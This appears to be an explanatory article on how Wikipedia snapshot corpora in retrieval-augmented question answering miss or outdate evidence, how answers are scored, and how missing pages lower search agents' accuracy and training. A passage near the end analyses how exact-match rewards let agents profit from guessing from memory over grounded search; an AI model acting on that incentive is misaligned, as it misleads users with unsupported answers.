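# How retrieval-augmented question answering depends on its corpus: missing pages, outdated facts and claims of generalisation

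## What is a fixed retrieval corpus, and what does it decide?

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a system searches a stored collection of text, called the retrieval corpus, and a language model reads the results before answering. In research, the corpus is most often a snapshot (or "dump") of English Wikipedia, a copy saved on one date that does not include later edits.

One reason to freeze the corpus is that two systems can be compared fairly only if both can search the same text. Another is that changing the text takes a lot of computation, because many search indexes hold a precomputed vector for every passage, and a new snapshot means computing all of them again. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) tied eleven datasets to a single snapshot, partly because each had come with its own version of Wikipedia or with some other source. The drawback is that the choice of corpus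 determines in advance which facts a system can look up, however good its other parts are.

### One question, two searches

The standard design has two parts. The first is the retriever, which picks passages for a query. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, define it as a function that takes a question *q* and a corpus *C* and returns a much smaller set of texts:

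R(q, C) = C_F, where C_F ⊂ C and |C_F| = k

In their experiments, *k* was typically between 20 and 100, out of 21 million passages cut from a December 2018 snapshot that researchers now call Wiki-18. Their retriever uses one neural network to turn the question into a vector and another to do the same for each passage, then selects the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the question's. Older retrievers such as BM25 match keywords. The second part of the design produces an answer from the retrieved passages. In 2020 this was a "reader" that copied a span out of a passage; today it is usually a generator, a language model that writes the answer from the question and the passages.

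Answering a multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, often from different pages, and one search is often not enough. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) traced an example from the HotpotQA dataset. To answer it, a system must find the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior ice hockey team, played their home games.

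1. The system searched with the question itself. The retriever returned the team's page, which has the name of the arena (the Androscoggin Bank Colisée), and a page about the Bangor Auditorium, a different arena in Maine with 5,948 seats.
2. The generator answered 5,948. It had the right building and had attached the other building's number to it.
3. The system joined this first answer to the question and searched again. The query now contained the words "Androscoggin Bank Colisée", and the retriever found the Colisée's own page, with a capacity of 4,000 and 3,677 seats.
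4. The generator answered 3,677, which is correct.

The arena's name is the bridge fact here, the intermediate fact that tells the system what to look up next. Because the name isn't in the question, a single search tends to miss the second page. In *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured how often a keyword search finds both gold documents, the pages that the dataset's makers had marked as containing the evidence. Both were among the 20 best matches for only 35.1% of HotpotQA questions. Adding the pages linked from those 20 raised the figure to 75.4%. Newer systems often let the model write the second query. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes its own queries as it reasons and receives three passages after each one, until it commits to an answer. A model that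 works this way is called a search agent.

If the Colisée's page is removed from the snapshot, neither a better retriever nor more searches can bring it back, because the retriever can only return a subset of *C*. Unless another page has the seat count, the system is stuck at step 2, and it still has the Bangor figure. If the team's page is removed instead, the Colisée's page is still there, but the system has lost the fact that would have led to it. A question is answerable under a corpus only when the corpus contains all of its evidence, which becomes less likely with each hop. If a corpus held 90% of the needed pages, and pages went missing independently, it would hold the full evidence for 81% of two-page questions and about 66% of four-page ones.

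This is a ceiling, and real systems can fall far short of it even when nothing is missing. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, gave a baseline model ten paragraphs per question, two of them gold, and it answered 45% of test questions correctly. When it had to find the paragraphs among more than five million Wikipedia introductions, the score fell to 25%. Almost all of the loss came from bridge questions. Scores barely fell on questions that compare two named things, since both names are in the query. The model is old and weak by current standards, but with any system, a wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether the page was missing or the retriever failed to find it.

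### Why a correct answer does not prove retrieval

A right answer is also ambiguous, because language models can state many facts from their trained weights alone. Researchers call this store parametric memory and measure it by switching retrieval off, so that the model answers closed-book. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, this way. It answered 41% of questions correctly on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 3% on the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue. On another multi-hop dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 25.0% closed-book and 23.5% with one round of retrieval, so the passages did not help on balance.

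The larger model that Shao and colleagues used, text-davinci-003, scored 60.0% on the small dataset Bamboogle when it reasoned step by step without retrieval, and 59.2% after two rounds of search. On HotpotQA, the system answered 87% of questions correctly when a retrieved passage mentioned the answer, and 41% when none did.

The most direct evidence comes from *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), in which Zhao, Ding and colleagues trained search agents by reinforcement learning. Wiki-18 lacked the gold evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. An agent trained with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, and 831 of them correctly on every attempt. Zhao and colleagues attribute this largely to parametric memory, which is probably right for many of the questions. The agent may also have guessed some answers correctly. In *Constructing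 A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) report that 31% of the answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA are "yes" or "no". Or the agent may have found the fact on another page, because the gold label covers only the pages that the dataset's makers used. When Petroni and colleagues paid annotators to look for further evidence pages for one single-hop dataset, the average rose from 1 page per question to 1.57.

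### Present, absent or stale

A fact needed to answer a question is in one of three states, depending on the corpus and the date the question refers to. It is **present** if a passage states it correctly, as with the Colisée's seats. It is **absent** if no passage states it. Asai and colleagues give the example of a search query about a television show broadcast in 2018, put to a 2017 snapshot. A fact can also be absent because it was removed when the pages were cleaned. It is **stale** if a passage states something that was true when the page was saved but is no longer true at the date the question refers to.

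One HotpotQA question depends on a fact that can go out of date. It asks which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, plays for. The bridge fact, that Buddy Hield won the award, will not change. The second fact, that he plays for the Sacramento Kings, stops being true when he changes teams, and the question doesn't specify a date. A careful system could in principle notice that a fact is missing from the corpus, but an outdated passage looks exactly like a current one. If the outdated fact is the bridge, the next search goes to the wrong page.

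### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in this research, and Jin and colleagues used all seven together. The table gives the size of the evaluation set papers usually use for each, and a Wikipedia date where a source states one.

| Dataset | Questions | Hops | Usual evaluation set | Wikipedia date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real Google searches | 1 | 3,610 | – |
| TriviaQA | Written by trivia enthusiasts | 1 | 11,313 | – |
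| PopQA | Short questions about one entity | 1 | 14,267 | – |
| HotpotQA | Written by crowd workers shown two pages | 2 | 7,405 | 1 October 2017 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Generated from templates | 2 (some need 4 pages) | 12,576 | – |
| MuSiQue | Single-hop questions joined into chains | 2–4 | 2,417 | – |
| Bamboogle | Written by hand | 2 | 125 | – |

The sizes for the first two come from Karpukhin and colleagues, and the rest come from Xiong and Zhang's *SimpleWikiSearch* (2026). The hop counts for MuSiQue and Bamboogle follow the descriptions in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) and *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026). Ho and colleagues built 2WikiMultiHopQA from Wikipedia summaries and Wikidata, a companion database of structured facts. The main text of their paper doesn't give a date for either source.

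All of these sets have flaws. Yang and colleagues checked 100 HotpotQA evaluation questions by hand and judged that 6% needed only one page and 2% had no answer in the evidence. In a similar check of 100 training questions, Ho and colleagues found eight where the Wikipedia text did not support the Wikidata fact behind the question. Bamboogle is so small that each question is worth 0.8 of a percentage point. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so small differences in score mean little. Papers often use only part of the larger sets. Shao and colleagues took 500 questions from each, and Zhao and colleagues took up to 1,000.

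### The two standard corpora

**Wiki-18** is a collection of 21,015,324 passages that Karpukhin and colleagues made from the English Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages, split the remaining text into separate 100-word blocks and put the article's title in front of each block. They built it to test single-hop question answering, but it has since become a default for multi-hop questions too, including those in HotpotQA, whose own pages date from almost fifteen months earlier. *GrepSeek* (2026) still uses it.

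The **KILT** corpus uses the snapshot of 1 August 2019 and has 5.9 million articles, or 22,220,793 passages when cut into 100-word pieces in the same way, according to Xiong and Zhang. It differs from the other corpora in how Petroni and colleagues handled the questions. They looked for each question's original evidence in the new snapshot and dropped development and test items where the best-matching text was too different, but kept all the training items. This removed 18% of the development and test items on average, excluding the entity linking task. The remaining questions are meant to be answerable from KILT, so a score on them doesn't measure performance on the questions that the change of snapshot broke.

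Some researchers use different dumps for different datasets. Shao and colleagues searched a 2017 dump for HotpotQA, the 2018 dump for 2WikiMultiHopQA and a 2021 dump for the rest. Asai and colleagues also matched dumps to datasets, and warned that the common practice of using one dump for every dataset can make comparisons inconsistent or even unfair.

### How an answer gets its mark

Each dataset comes with an answer key, the reference answers for its questions. **Exact match** (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference after simple normalisation, usually lower-casing the text and removing punctuation and articles. **F1** gives partial credit for shared words. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In **marking by a language model**, the model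 is given the question, the answer and the reference, and labels the answer right or wrong.

The hockey arena question shows how these measures can score the same answer differently. The reference answer in HotpotQA is "3,677 seated". A system that answers "3,677" gets zero for exact match. Its *P* is 1 and its *R* is ½, so its F1 is 0.67. A competent marking model would accept the answer.

Such cases are common enough to change results. Shao and colleagues inspected 80 answers on which exact match and their marking model disagreed, and the model was right on 78. One was "Netherlands" where the key had "Dutch". The two share no words, so F1 would also be zero. Xiong and Zhang compared models on 300 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 trailed the small open model Qwen3.5-9B by 14 points on F1 but was level with it when a model marked the answers, probably because GPT-5.4 wrote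 longer or reworded answers. String matching also ties the score to the wording of one snapshot. Asai and colleagues cite a question about Kenya's rank on a corruption index, for which the reference answer is "low". Editors later rewrote the sentence to say that Kenya has "a high degree of corruption", so a system that copies its answer from the newer page cannot produce "low".

A marking model can handle rewording, but it still judges answers against the reference answer. Xiong and Zhang instructed theirs to reject any answer that contradicts it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) describes a Natural Questions item about which team the American football player Robert Griffin III plays for. The reference answer is "currently a free agent", but in the late-2018 Wikipedia dump he is with the Baltimore Ravens. A system that finds the Ravens passage and reports it faithfully scores zero on both exact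 match and F1, and a marking model that follows Xiong and Zhang's instructions would fail it too.

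## Why are needed pages and facts missing from a Wikipedia snapshot?

A corpus lacks edits made after its snapshot, and it can also lack text that was on Wikipedia that day, because the software that turns a dump into searchable passages discards some of it. Wiki-18 has only about 3.2 million articles, while Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023) extracted 5.6 million from the same dump in *Pre-processing Matters! Improved Wikipedia Corpora for Open-Domain Question Answering*.

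### Pages that the dump doesn't have

The June 2026 dump that Xiong and Zhang indexed has 7,189,602 articles, about 1.3 million more than KILT's August 2019 dump. Most of the new pages make no difference to an old dataset, because its questions were written before the pages existed. Needed pages can be missing when the dataset is newer than the corpus. For example, *GrepSeek* runs 2WikiMultiHopQA, which came out in 2020, on Wiki-18. A question about a film first announced in 2019 would need a page that did not exist when Wiki-18 was made.

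Editors also rename, merge and delete pages. If the Androscoggin Bank Colisée changed sponsor between two dumps, its page would probably get a new title, and a lookup by the old title would fail even though the text was still there. Researchers can usually find a renamed page because Wikipedia keeps redirects from old titles. Merged pages are harder to trace. If editors merged the Lewiston Maineiacs page into an article about the league, the old title would redirect to that article, which might not include the sentence naming the arena. If they deleted the page, there would be no redirect.

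All of this can happen between the dump behind a dataset and the dump a system searches. For HotpotQA and Wiki-18, that gap is more than a year. MuSiQue is harder to date because its questions are built from five older reading-comprehension datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that Wiki-18 lacks 295,331 documents from three multi-hop datasets.

### Tables, infoboxes, lists and very short articles

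Wiki-18 contains only running text, so it lacks any answer that Wikipedia gives only in a table. According to *UniK-QA* (2020), English Wikipedia has more than 3 million tables, counting infoboxes, and they contain the answers to about a quarter of the Natural Questions dataset. *Open Domain Question Answering over Tables via Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes a set of 11,000 Natural Questions examples whose answer is in a table. Some of these answers may also appear in running text, so neither figure measures the share that a text-only corpus loses.

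To measure the loss, Tamber and colleagues went back to the original dump and turned each table row into a sentence by putting the column header in front of each cell, as in "Relationship: Lecturer, Discipline: Mathematics". They treated infoboxes similarly and made each list item a separate sentence. They then trained a new retriever and a new reader for every version of the corpus, so that the comparison didn't favour a version that an existing system was tuned to. The scores are exact match on the test questions.

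| Corpus version | Passages (millions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-word blocks, text only | 24.0 | 51.1 | 70.4 |
| Six-sentence windows, text only | 34.0 | 52.4 | 70.7 |
| Six-sentence windows, with tables, infoboxes and lists | 76.7 | 54.8 | 71.8 |
| Eight-sentence windows, text only | 25.6 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Eight-sentence windows, with tables, infoboxes and lists | 57.1 | 55.0 | 72.3 |

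Restoring the tables, infoboxes and lists added between 1.1 and 2.4 points but more than doubled the number of passages to search. That gain is far less than a quarter of the questions. Many of the answers in tables are probably in the prose as well, and the reader model will have missed some of the restored ones. On SQuAD, whose questions were written from paragraphs of prose, the extra passages slightly reduced the share of questions for which keyword search found an answer in its top 20 results, from 74.1% to 72.7%.

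These results are from 2023 and use a small model, and every dataset in the study is single-hop. Multi-hop questions may well lose more, since their bridge facts are often in film casts, team squads and lists of works, but the study doesn't test this.

The missing 2.4 million articles appear to be mostly those under 100 words, which Tamber and colleagues put back in all their versions. Restoring them hardly affected keyword search on single-hop questions. The top-20 figure moved by at most 1.2 points on any of the five datasets, and fell on four. Restoring them could matter much more for multi-hop questions. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA come from the opening text of pages, and a two-sentence page about a minor film can name the director needed for the next search. Some of the 295,331 documents that Zhao and colleagues counted are probably pages like this.

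### Introductions only, and blocks of 100 words

HotpotQA's corpus contains only the introductory paragraph of each page, which suits its own questions. According to *LakeQA* (2026), HotpotQA's makers took the first paragraph of every page, connected two paragraphs if one had a hyperlink to the other, and asked annotators for questions that needed both. The corpus therefore includes the Colisée's seat count, but if the article names the architect only further down, the corpus can't be used to answer a question about the architect. Asai and colleagues searched introductions for HotpotQA but full articles for Natural Questions and SQuAD.

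Other researchers search much smaller collections. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports HotpotQA results on the full set of 5,233,235 introductions and on a pool of 9,811 passages, made from the gold and distractor paragraphs of the sampled questions. No gold paragraph can be missing from this pool, and it is more than 500 times smaller than the full set, so a score on it is weak evidence of how well a system would perform when searching Wikipedia.

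Splitting can damage a fact without removing it. A block of exactly 100 words may end mid-sentence, leaving "In 2009 he joined" in one passage and the name of the club in the next. The page title in front of each block identifies the article's subject, but it doesn't help with a sentence about somebody else. Tamber and colleagues avoided broken sentences by using overlapping windows of whole sentences. With six-sentence windows, the first passage has sentences 1 to 6 and the second has 4 to 9. With text only, six-sentence windows raised the Natural Questions score by 1.3 points and eight-sentence windows raised it by 2.1, while the TriviaQA score barely changed. The windows are also longer on average than the blocks, at 109 and 141 words against 95, so part of the gain may come from giving the reader more text. Xiong and Zhang used much longer chunks, of about 1,536 tokens, that follow the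 sections of an article.

### How KILT moved old questions to one snapshot

Petroni and colleagues fitted each question to KILT's snapshot in four steps.

1. They looked for the original evidence page in the new snapshot, following redirects if its title had changed.
2. They scanned that page for the stretch of text most similar to the original evidence. Their measure was BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many word sequences two texts share.
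3. They made this stretch the new evidence.
4. They dropped a development or test item if any part of its evidence scored below 0.5.

The rule removes a larger share of multi-hop questions, because every piece of evidence has to pass. It cut HotpotQA's development set from 7,405 questions to 5,600 and its test set from 7,405 to 5,569, a loss of about a quarter, compared with the average of 18%. HotpotQA questions have 2.4 pieces of evidence on average, so a failure rate of 11% per piece would be enough to produce this loss.

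BLEU compares wording, so it is an imperfect guide to whether the fact is still there. The rewritten sentence about corruption in Kenya has the same meaning as the old one, but by the standard formula it scores only about 0.33 to 0.49 against the old version, depending on how punctuation is handled. KILT's rule would therefore drop the question. But if an editor changes only a player's two-word team name in a 20-word sentence, the new version scores about 0.80 and passes, although the old answer is now wrong.

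Human annotators found that some bad items had got through. Petroni and colleagues showed them the gold passages for Natural Questions, partly to find questions that the snapshot couldn't answer, and removed a further 8%. That figure is rough because the annotators often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When the page is there but the fact is not

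The gold page can remain in the snapshot after every step above and still not state the fact. For example, if the question is where Trey Parker was born, a passage about the television series *South Park* might name him as the creator but not give his birthplace. This example comes from the instructions for a language model used as a judge in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026).

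They ran GPT-4.1-mini on the 2,417 evaluation questions of MuSiQue. The model split each question into steps, and BM25 returned three passages per step, which accumulated as the model went on. The judge, also GPT-4.1-mini, read the passages collected up to that point and decided whether they answered the sub-question for that step. It did not see the expected answer. The 6,401 steps divided like this:

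- In 1,962 (30.7%), the system had not retrieved the gold passage.
- In 1,749 (27.3%), it had the gold passage, but the judge found that the fact was missing.
- In 2,690 (42.0%), it had the gold passage and the fact.

The corpus consisted of MuSiQue's own paragraphs, so it contained every gold passage. The 30.7% are therefore failures to find a passage, not gaps in the corpus. Only the 27.3%, which the paper calls extraction failures, could be caused by the text. Mo and colleagues calculate that these make up 47% of all deficient steps and conclude that a perfect retriever would leave nearly half of the problem unsolved. They also checked the other passages containing the answer string, and in 97.7% of these cases none stated the fact.

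The 27.3% figure is probably much too high. The same paper also reports that extraction failures stay at around 9% of steps at every depth, and the difference comes from what counts as having the gold passage. The strict criterion requires the search at that step to have returned the passage. That happened in 3,275 steps, and the judge rejected 598 of them, which is 9.3% of all steps. The looser criterion only requires the passage to be somewhere in the accumulated set. Subtracting the strict counts from the looser ones shows that this adds about 1,160 steps, of which the judge rejected all but 13.

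A rejection rate of 99% is hard to believe, because the rate is 18% under the strict criterion and the judge accepted about 23% of steps even when the gold passage was missing. A possible explanation is that in these extra steps the gold passage turned up only later, so the judge never read it. Even if this is wrong, the strict count is the better estimate of how often MuSiQue's text lacks the fact. By that count, extraction failures make up less than a fifth of the steps that the judge found unanswerable.

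Even 9% may be too high, because the judge tends to miss answers that are present. Mo and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 200 examples, 100 per label. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 16, and in 12 of those the judge had chosen "not answerable" where the human found an answer. If the sample was picked using the judge's own labels, about 12% of its "not answerable" verdicts are wrong, or some 390 steps over the whole run. The judge can make this mistake only where the fact is present, as it usually is where the gold passage is, so many of the 390 could be among the 598.

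Mo and colleagues repeated the run with Contriever, a vector-based retriever, and the strict count rose from 598 to 725. Where both retrievers had found the gold passage, 77% of BM25's extraction failures were also failures with Contriever, which they take as a sign that the fault is in the corpus. This is weak evidence, because the same judge read the same gold passage both times and would tend to repeat its mistakes. Better evidence comes from a second round of searching. Reranking a longer list of results improved accuracy by 25.3 points where the gold passage had been missing, while further retrieval made almost no difference to the extraction failures.

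On 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA, the rate of extraction failures was 3.1% with BM25 and 4.5% with Contriever. These figures should be compared with MuSiQue's 9%, not its 27%. A lower rate is to be expected, because HotpotQA's annotators could see both paragraphs when they wrote their questions. In MuSiQue, 36% of the sub-questions are in a shorthand derived from a knowledge graph, such as "Learjet 60 » manufacturer", and the paragraph matched to a fact from the graph may not contain that fact. Ho and colleagues found the same fault when they checked 2WikiMultiHopQA by hand. On that dataset, Mo and colleagues report extraction failure rates of 2.7% for comparison questions and 16.6% for multi-step ones.

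### An audit without a judge

Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *CONRAG*, were building a system that finds the chain of facts between two named things, so they needed questions from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA that form a single chain. One asks where the director of the 1990 film *Whispers* was born, and its chain runs from *Whispers* to Douglas Jackson to Montreal. For each link, they checked whether all the words in both names appear in the gold documents that are supposed to connect them.

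At least one link had no support in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions (1.4%). Mo and colleagues count steps rather than questions, so their figures are better compared with the share of links that lack support. The MuSiQue questions contain 5,192 links, and the paper's breakdown implies that between 6% and 11% of them lack support, which is close to Mo and colleagues' strict figure of 9% and far from their 27%.

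The agreement is encouraging but loose, because word matching accepts some bad links and rejects some good ones. For example, it accepts a page that mentions Trey Parker and Colorado without saying that he was born there. In 163 of the MuSiQue questions, the name that failed to match was the starting point of the chain. GPT-4o-mini had picked out that name for many questions, and a hand check of 100 such names found that 92 were right.

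The unsupported links affect scores. When Bänziger and colleagues left those questions out, the share of gold links their system recovered on MuSiQue rose from 28.4% to 32.4%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it rose by 0.1 percentage points.

### What each measure of coverage gets wrong

In the MuSiQue run by Mo and colleagues, the share of steps that had their evidence depends on the measure. It is 69% if the gold passage counts wherever it turned up, 60% if the answer string has to appear in the text, 51% if the search at that step has to return the gold passage, and 49% if the judge has to find the fact. Anyone measuring the coverage of a whole corpus faces the same choice.

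| Measure | Coverage looks too high when | Coverage looks too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Title match | the page is there but has lost its tables or never stated the fact | editors renamed the page, or another page states the fact |
| Text match | a small edit changed the fact and left the rest of the sentence alone | editors reworded the sentence |
| Answer string | the answer appears in an unrelated sentence | the page uses another name or spelling |
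| Judged fact | the judge accepts a passage that is merely on the topic | the judge overlooks a fact that is there |

For title matching, the two errors may be similar in size. The judge found no answer in 18% of the steps where the search returned the gold passage, and another passage contained the answer in 15% of the steps where the search missed it.

Searching for the answer string errs more in one direction, by accepting pages that contain the answer but don't support it. TriviaQA identified the Wikipedia pages that a question mentions and kept a page as evidence if the answer appeared on it. It estimates that only 79.7% of the pages it kept support the answer. The method is least reliable for short, common answers, such as years and country names, because they appear on many pages by chance.

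A judge comes closest to measuring whether the needed facts are present, but it can assess only the text it receives. Mo and colleagues gave their judge the text that the retriever had found, so the 49% reflects both the retriever and the corpus. To measure the corpus alone, a researcher would have to give the judge the gold pages directly, then search the rest of the corpus for any facts those pages lack.

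## How much accuracy do missing pages cost on multi-hop questions?

One missing page is enough to make a multi-hop question unanswerable from the corpus, so the share of affected questions is usually larger than the share of missing pages. But systems still answer some of these questions correctly, which reduces the loss in accuracy. A coverage figure therefore does not directly give that loss.

### From missing pages to lost points

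If each needed page is in the corpus with probability *c*, and pages go missing independently, a question that needs *n* pages is answerable with probability *c*ⁿ. At 90% coverage, this gives 73% for three pages, compared with the earlier figures of 81% for two and 66% for four. Many datasets mix questions with different numbers of hops. The MuSiQue questions that Bänziger and colleagues used include 1,252 with two hops, 568 with three and 246 with four. If every hop needs its own page, 90% coverage would leave 77% of those questions answerable.

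In practice, gaps are not independent, because the pages needed for one question tend to be about related subjects and the same cause can remove several of them. If the cleaning software drops very short articles, a minor film and its director may well disappear together. This clustering leaves more questions answerable, since two gaps in the same question make one question unanswerable instead of two. Whatever the pattern, the answerable share must lie between 1 − *n*(1 − *c*), where no question loses more than one page, and *c*, where every affected question loses all its pages. With 90% coverage, that is 80% to 90% for two-page questions and 60% to 90% for four-page ones. The estimates that assume independence, 81% and 66%, are near the bottom of these ranges.

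Missing facts may affect questions differently from missing pages. Bänziger and colleagues found that 189 of 3,126 bridge facts in their MuSiQue questions lacked support in the documents they connect. These gaps affected 186 questions, close to the 184 expected if they were random. But the pages in these cases were present and lacked only the fact, and the gaps probably arose one link at a time when the dataset was built.

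The second step is to allow for correct answers without evidence:

accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*g*

Here *a* is the share of questions answerable from the corpus, *s* is the system's accuracy on those questions, and *g* is its accuracy on the rest. With *a* = 0.63, *s* = 0.60 and *g* = 0.25, overall accuracy is 0.378 + 0.0925, or about 0.47. A complete corpus would give 0.60, so the missing pages lower accuracy by 13 percentage points.

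The loss equals (1 − *a*)(*s* − *g*), provided the affected questions are otherwise about as hard as the rest. It depends heavily on *g*. In the example, the loss would be 22 points if the system never answered correctly without evidence, and under 4 points if it did so half the time. According to *MissDiag* (2026), which is about systems that answer from knowledge graphs, a drop in score combines the effects of the missing evidence, the system's response to it and the evaluation method. The same applies here.

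A fair test of how missing pages affect accuracy has to keep the questions the same and change the corpus. Comparing questions with and without gaps is not enough, because the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Mo and colleagues report that accuracy on MuSiQue was 68.7% for questions with no step flagged as lacking its fact and 8.5% for those with four flagged steps. But only four-hop questions can have four flagged steps, and they may be harder even with all the evidence.

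### The Wiki-18 audit and repair

Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They compared the gold documents in the training and validation sets of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with Wiki-18 and found that 295,331 were missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence, so 63% were answerable. If every question needed two pages and pages were missing independently of each other, this would mean that 79% of the needed pages were present.

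They don't say whether they matched documents by text or by title. Either way, they may have counted some reworded or renamed pages as missing, so some of the 3,321 questions may be answerable.

They then added all the missing gold documents to Wiki-18 and called the result Wiki-fixed. The new corpus and the trained agents are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

They trained search agents with four methods, which differ in how they give credit for a good answer:

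- **Search-R1** rewards only the final answer and gives every step of the attempt the same credit.
- **GiGPO** also compares steps from different attempts in which the agent had reached a similar point.
- **IGPO** also rewards each search according to how much it raised the model's probability of producing the reference answer.
- **Tree-GRPO** starts new branches partway through earlier attempts and compares how the branches turn out.

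Every agent in this experiment started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and could search in up to four turns. Zhao and colleagues trained each method once on Wiki-18 and once on Wiki-fixed, then tested every agent on both corpora. The 4,125 test questions included 1,000 from each of the three multi-hop datasets, 1,000 from PopQA and all 125 from Bamboogle. The scores below are exact match, averaged over four attempts per question.

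| Method | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-fixed | Trained on Wiki-fixed, tested on Wiki-18 | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-fixed | Trained on Wiki-18, tested on Wiki-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.49 | 39.89 | 43.69 | 36.15 |
| GiGPO | 47.23 | 37.76 | 44.11 | 36.86 |
| IGPO | 49.12 | 40.54 | 43.70 | 36.44 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.63 | 35.60 | 42.57 | 35.76 |

### The cost at test time

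Moving a finished agent from Wiki-fixed to Wiki-18 lowered its score by 6.8 to 9.6 points. Each comparison used the same agent and questions, so the corpus must have caused the drop. The Search-R1 agent trained on Wiki-fixed dropped the most, and its results varied widely by dataset.

| Dataset | Tested on Wiki-fixed | Tested on Wiki-18 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
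| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 70.55 | 45.95 | −24.60 | −35% |
| HotpotQA | 57.92 | 50.77 | −7.15 | −12% |
| MuSiQue | 27.02 | 21.47 | −5.55 | −21% |
| PopQA | 42.80 | 40.25 | −2.55 | −6% |
| Bamboogle | 47.00 | 49.00 | +2.00 | +4% |
| All questions | 49.49 | 39.89 | −9.60 | −19% |

2WikiMultiHopQA accounts for 6.0 of the 9.6 points lost on average. The average loss on the remaining questions is 4.8 points, so the overall average depends a lot on which datasets are in the test.

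The loss formula gives a rough estimate of how many 2WikiMultiHopQA questions lacked evidence in Wiki-18. Even if the agent got none of these questions right, they must have made up about 35% of the total to produce the 24.6-point loss. If it got a quarter of them right, the share rises to 54%. Both figures assume that the questions lacking evidence were of average difficulty. A likely reason so many lacked evidence is that Wiki-18 leaves out very short articles, such as those on minor films.

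The agent had less accuracy to lose on MuSiQue, because it answered only 27% of questions correctly even with the pages present, but its relative loss was larger there than on HotpotQA. HotpotQA's smaller relative loss could mean that Wiki-18 has more of the pages its questions need or that the agent copes better when pages are missing. The scores don't show which.

PopQA and Bamboogle are useful checks because the repair didn't target their questions. PopQA scores were still 2.4 to 3.5 points higher with Wiki-fixed than with Wiki-18 in all eight comparisons, presumably because some of the added pages were about the people and things in its questions. On Bamboogle, Wiki-fixed scored higher in three of the eight comparisons and Wiki-18 in five, with differences of at most 2 points. Two points is only two or three questions, so this is no evidence that the extra pages did harm.

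The agents also didn't search noticeably more when pages were missing. The Search-R1 agent in the table averaged 1.72 search turns on Wiki-fixed and 1.74 on Wiki-18, with a limit of four. Raising the limit to 32 on Wiki-fixed didn't change its average score of 49.49.

The main limit of this comparison is that Wiki-fixed also contains the gold pages of the test questions, because Zhao and colleagues added documents from the validation sets, which researchers usually test on. The experiment is therefore a good measure of how much complete coverage of known questions helps, but it probably overstates how much a corpus of the same size would help on new questions, whose pages nobody has added. The gain of 2.4 to 3.5 points on PopQA is a better guide to how much pages chosen for other questions help, although PopQA is single-hop.

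Some of the gain may also come from the wording of the added passages. The datasets were made from text with the same wording, so the passages could be easier to retrieve, and answers copied from them could be more likely to match the answer key. Adding the same facts in different wording would show how much the wording matters.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test live web search because the search fees for their roughly 100 experiments would have been too high. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent with web access would have found the missing facts elsewhere.

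### Why unanswerable questions still train the agent

Missing pages can also harm training. All four methods use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent learns by comparing its own attempts at the same question. With Search-R1, it works as follows.

1. The agent attempts a question eight times.
2. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. (A correct answer with too many answer tags earns 0.25.)
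3. The training program converts each reward *r* into an "advantage", (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. It makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely in future, and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. This includes the search queries.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question.

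Unanswerable questions still change the agent when it gets some of its eight attempts right and others wrong. In the Search-R1 run, this happened for 866 of the 3,321 unanswerable questions, or almost a tenth of the whole training set. There were 890 such questions for GiGPO, 859 for Tree-GRPO and 698 for IGPO. The Search-R1 agent learned nothing from the other unanswerable questions, because it failed every attempt at 1,624 of them and got 831 right every time.

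When some attempts at an unanswerable question succeed and others fail, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent searches badly in one attempt but guesses the right answer from parametric memory, while in another it searches sensibly, finds nothing and guesses wrong. Training then reinforces the bad queries and discourages the good ones. Agents were prompted to rely strictly on retrieved information and not to make anything up, but the reward doesn't measure whether they do. As *EchoSpec* (2026) points out, exact match also gives a wrong answer the same score as a refusal, so guessing never scores worse than refusing.

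IGPO's count of 698 probably understates the problem. IGPO scores individual searches as well as the final answer, so a question can affect the agent even when all eight answers are wrong.

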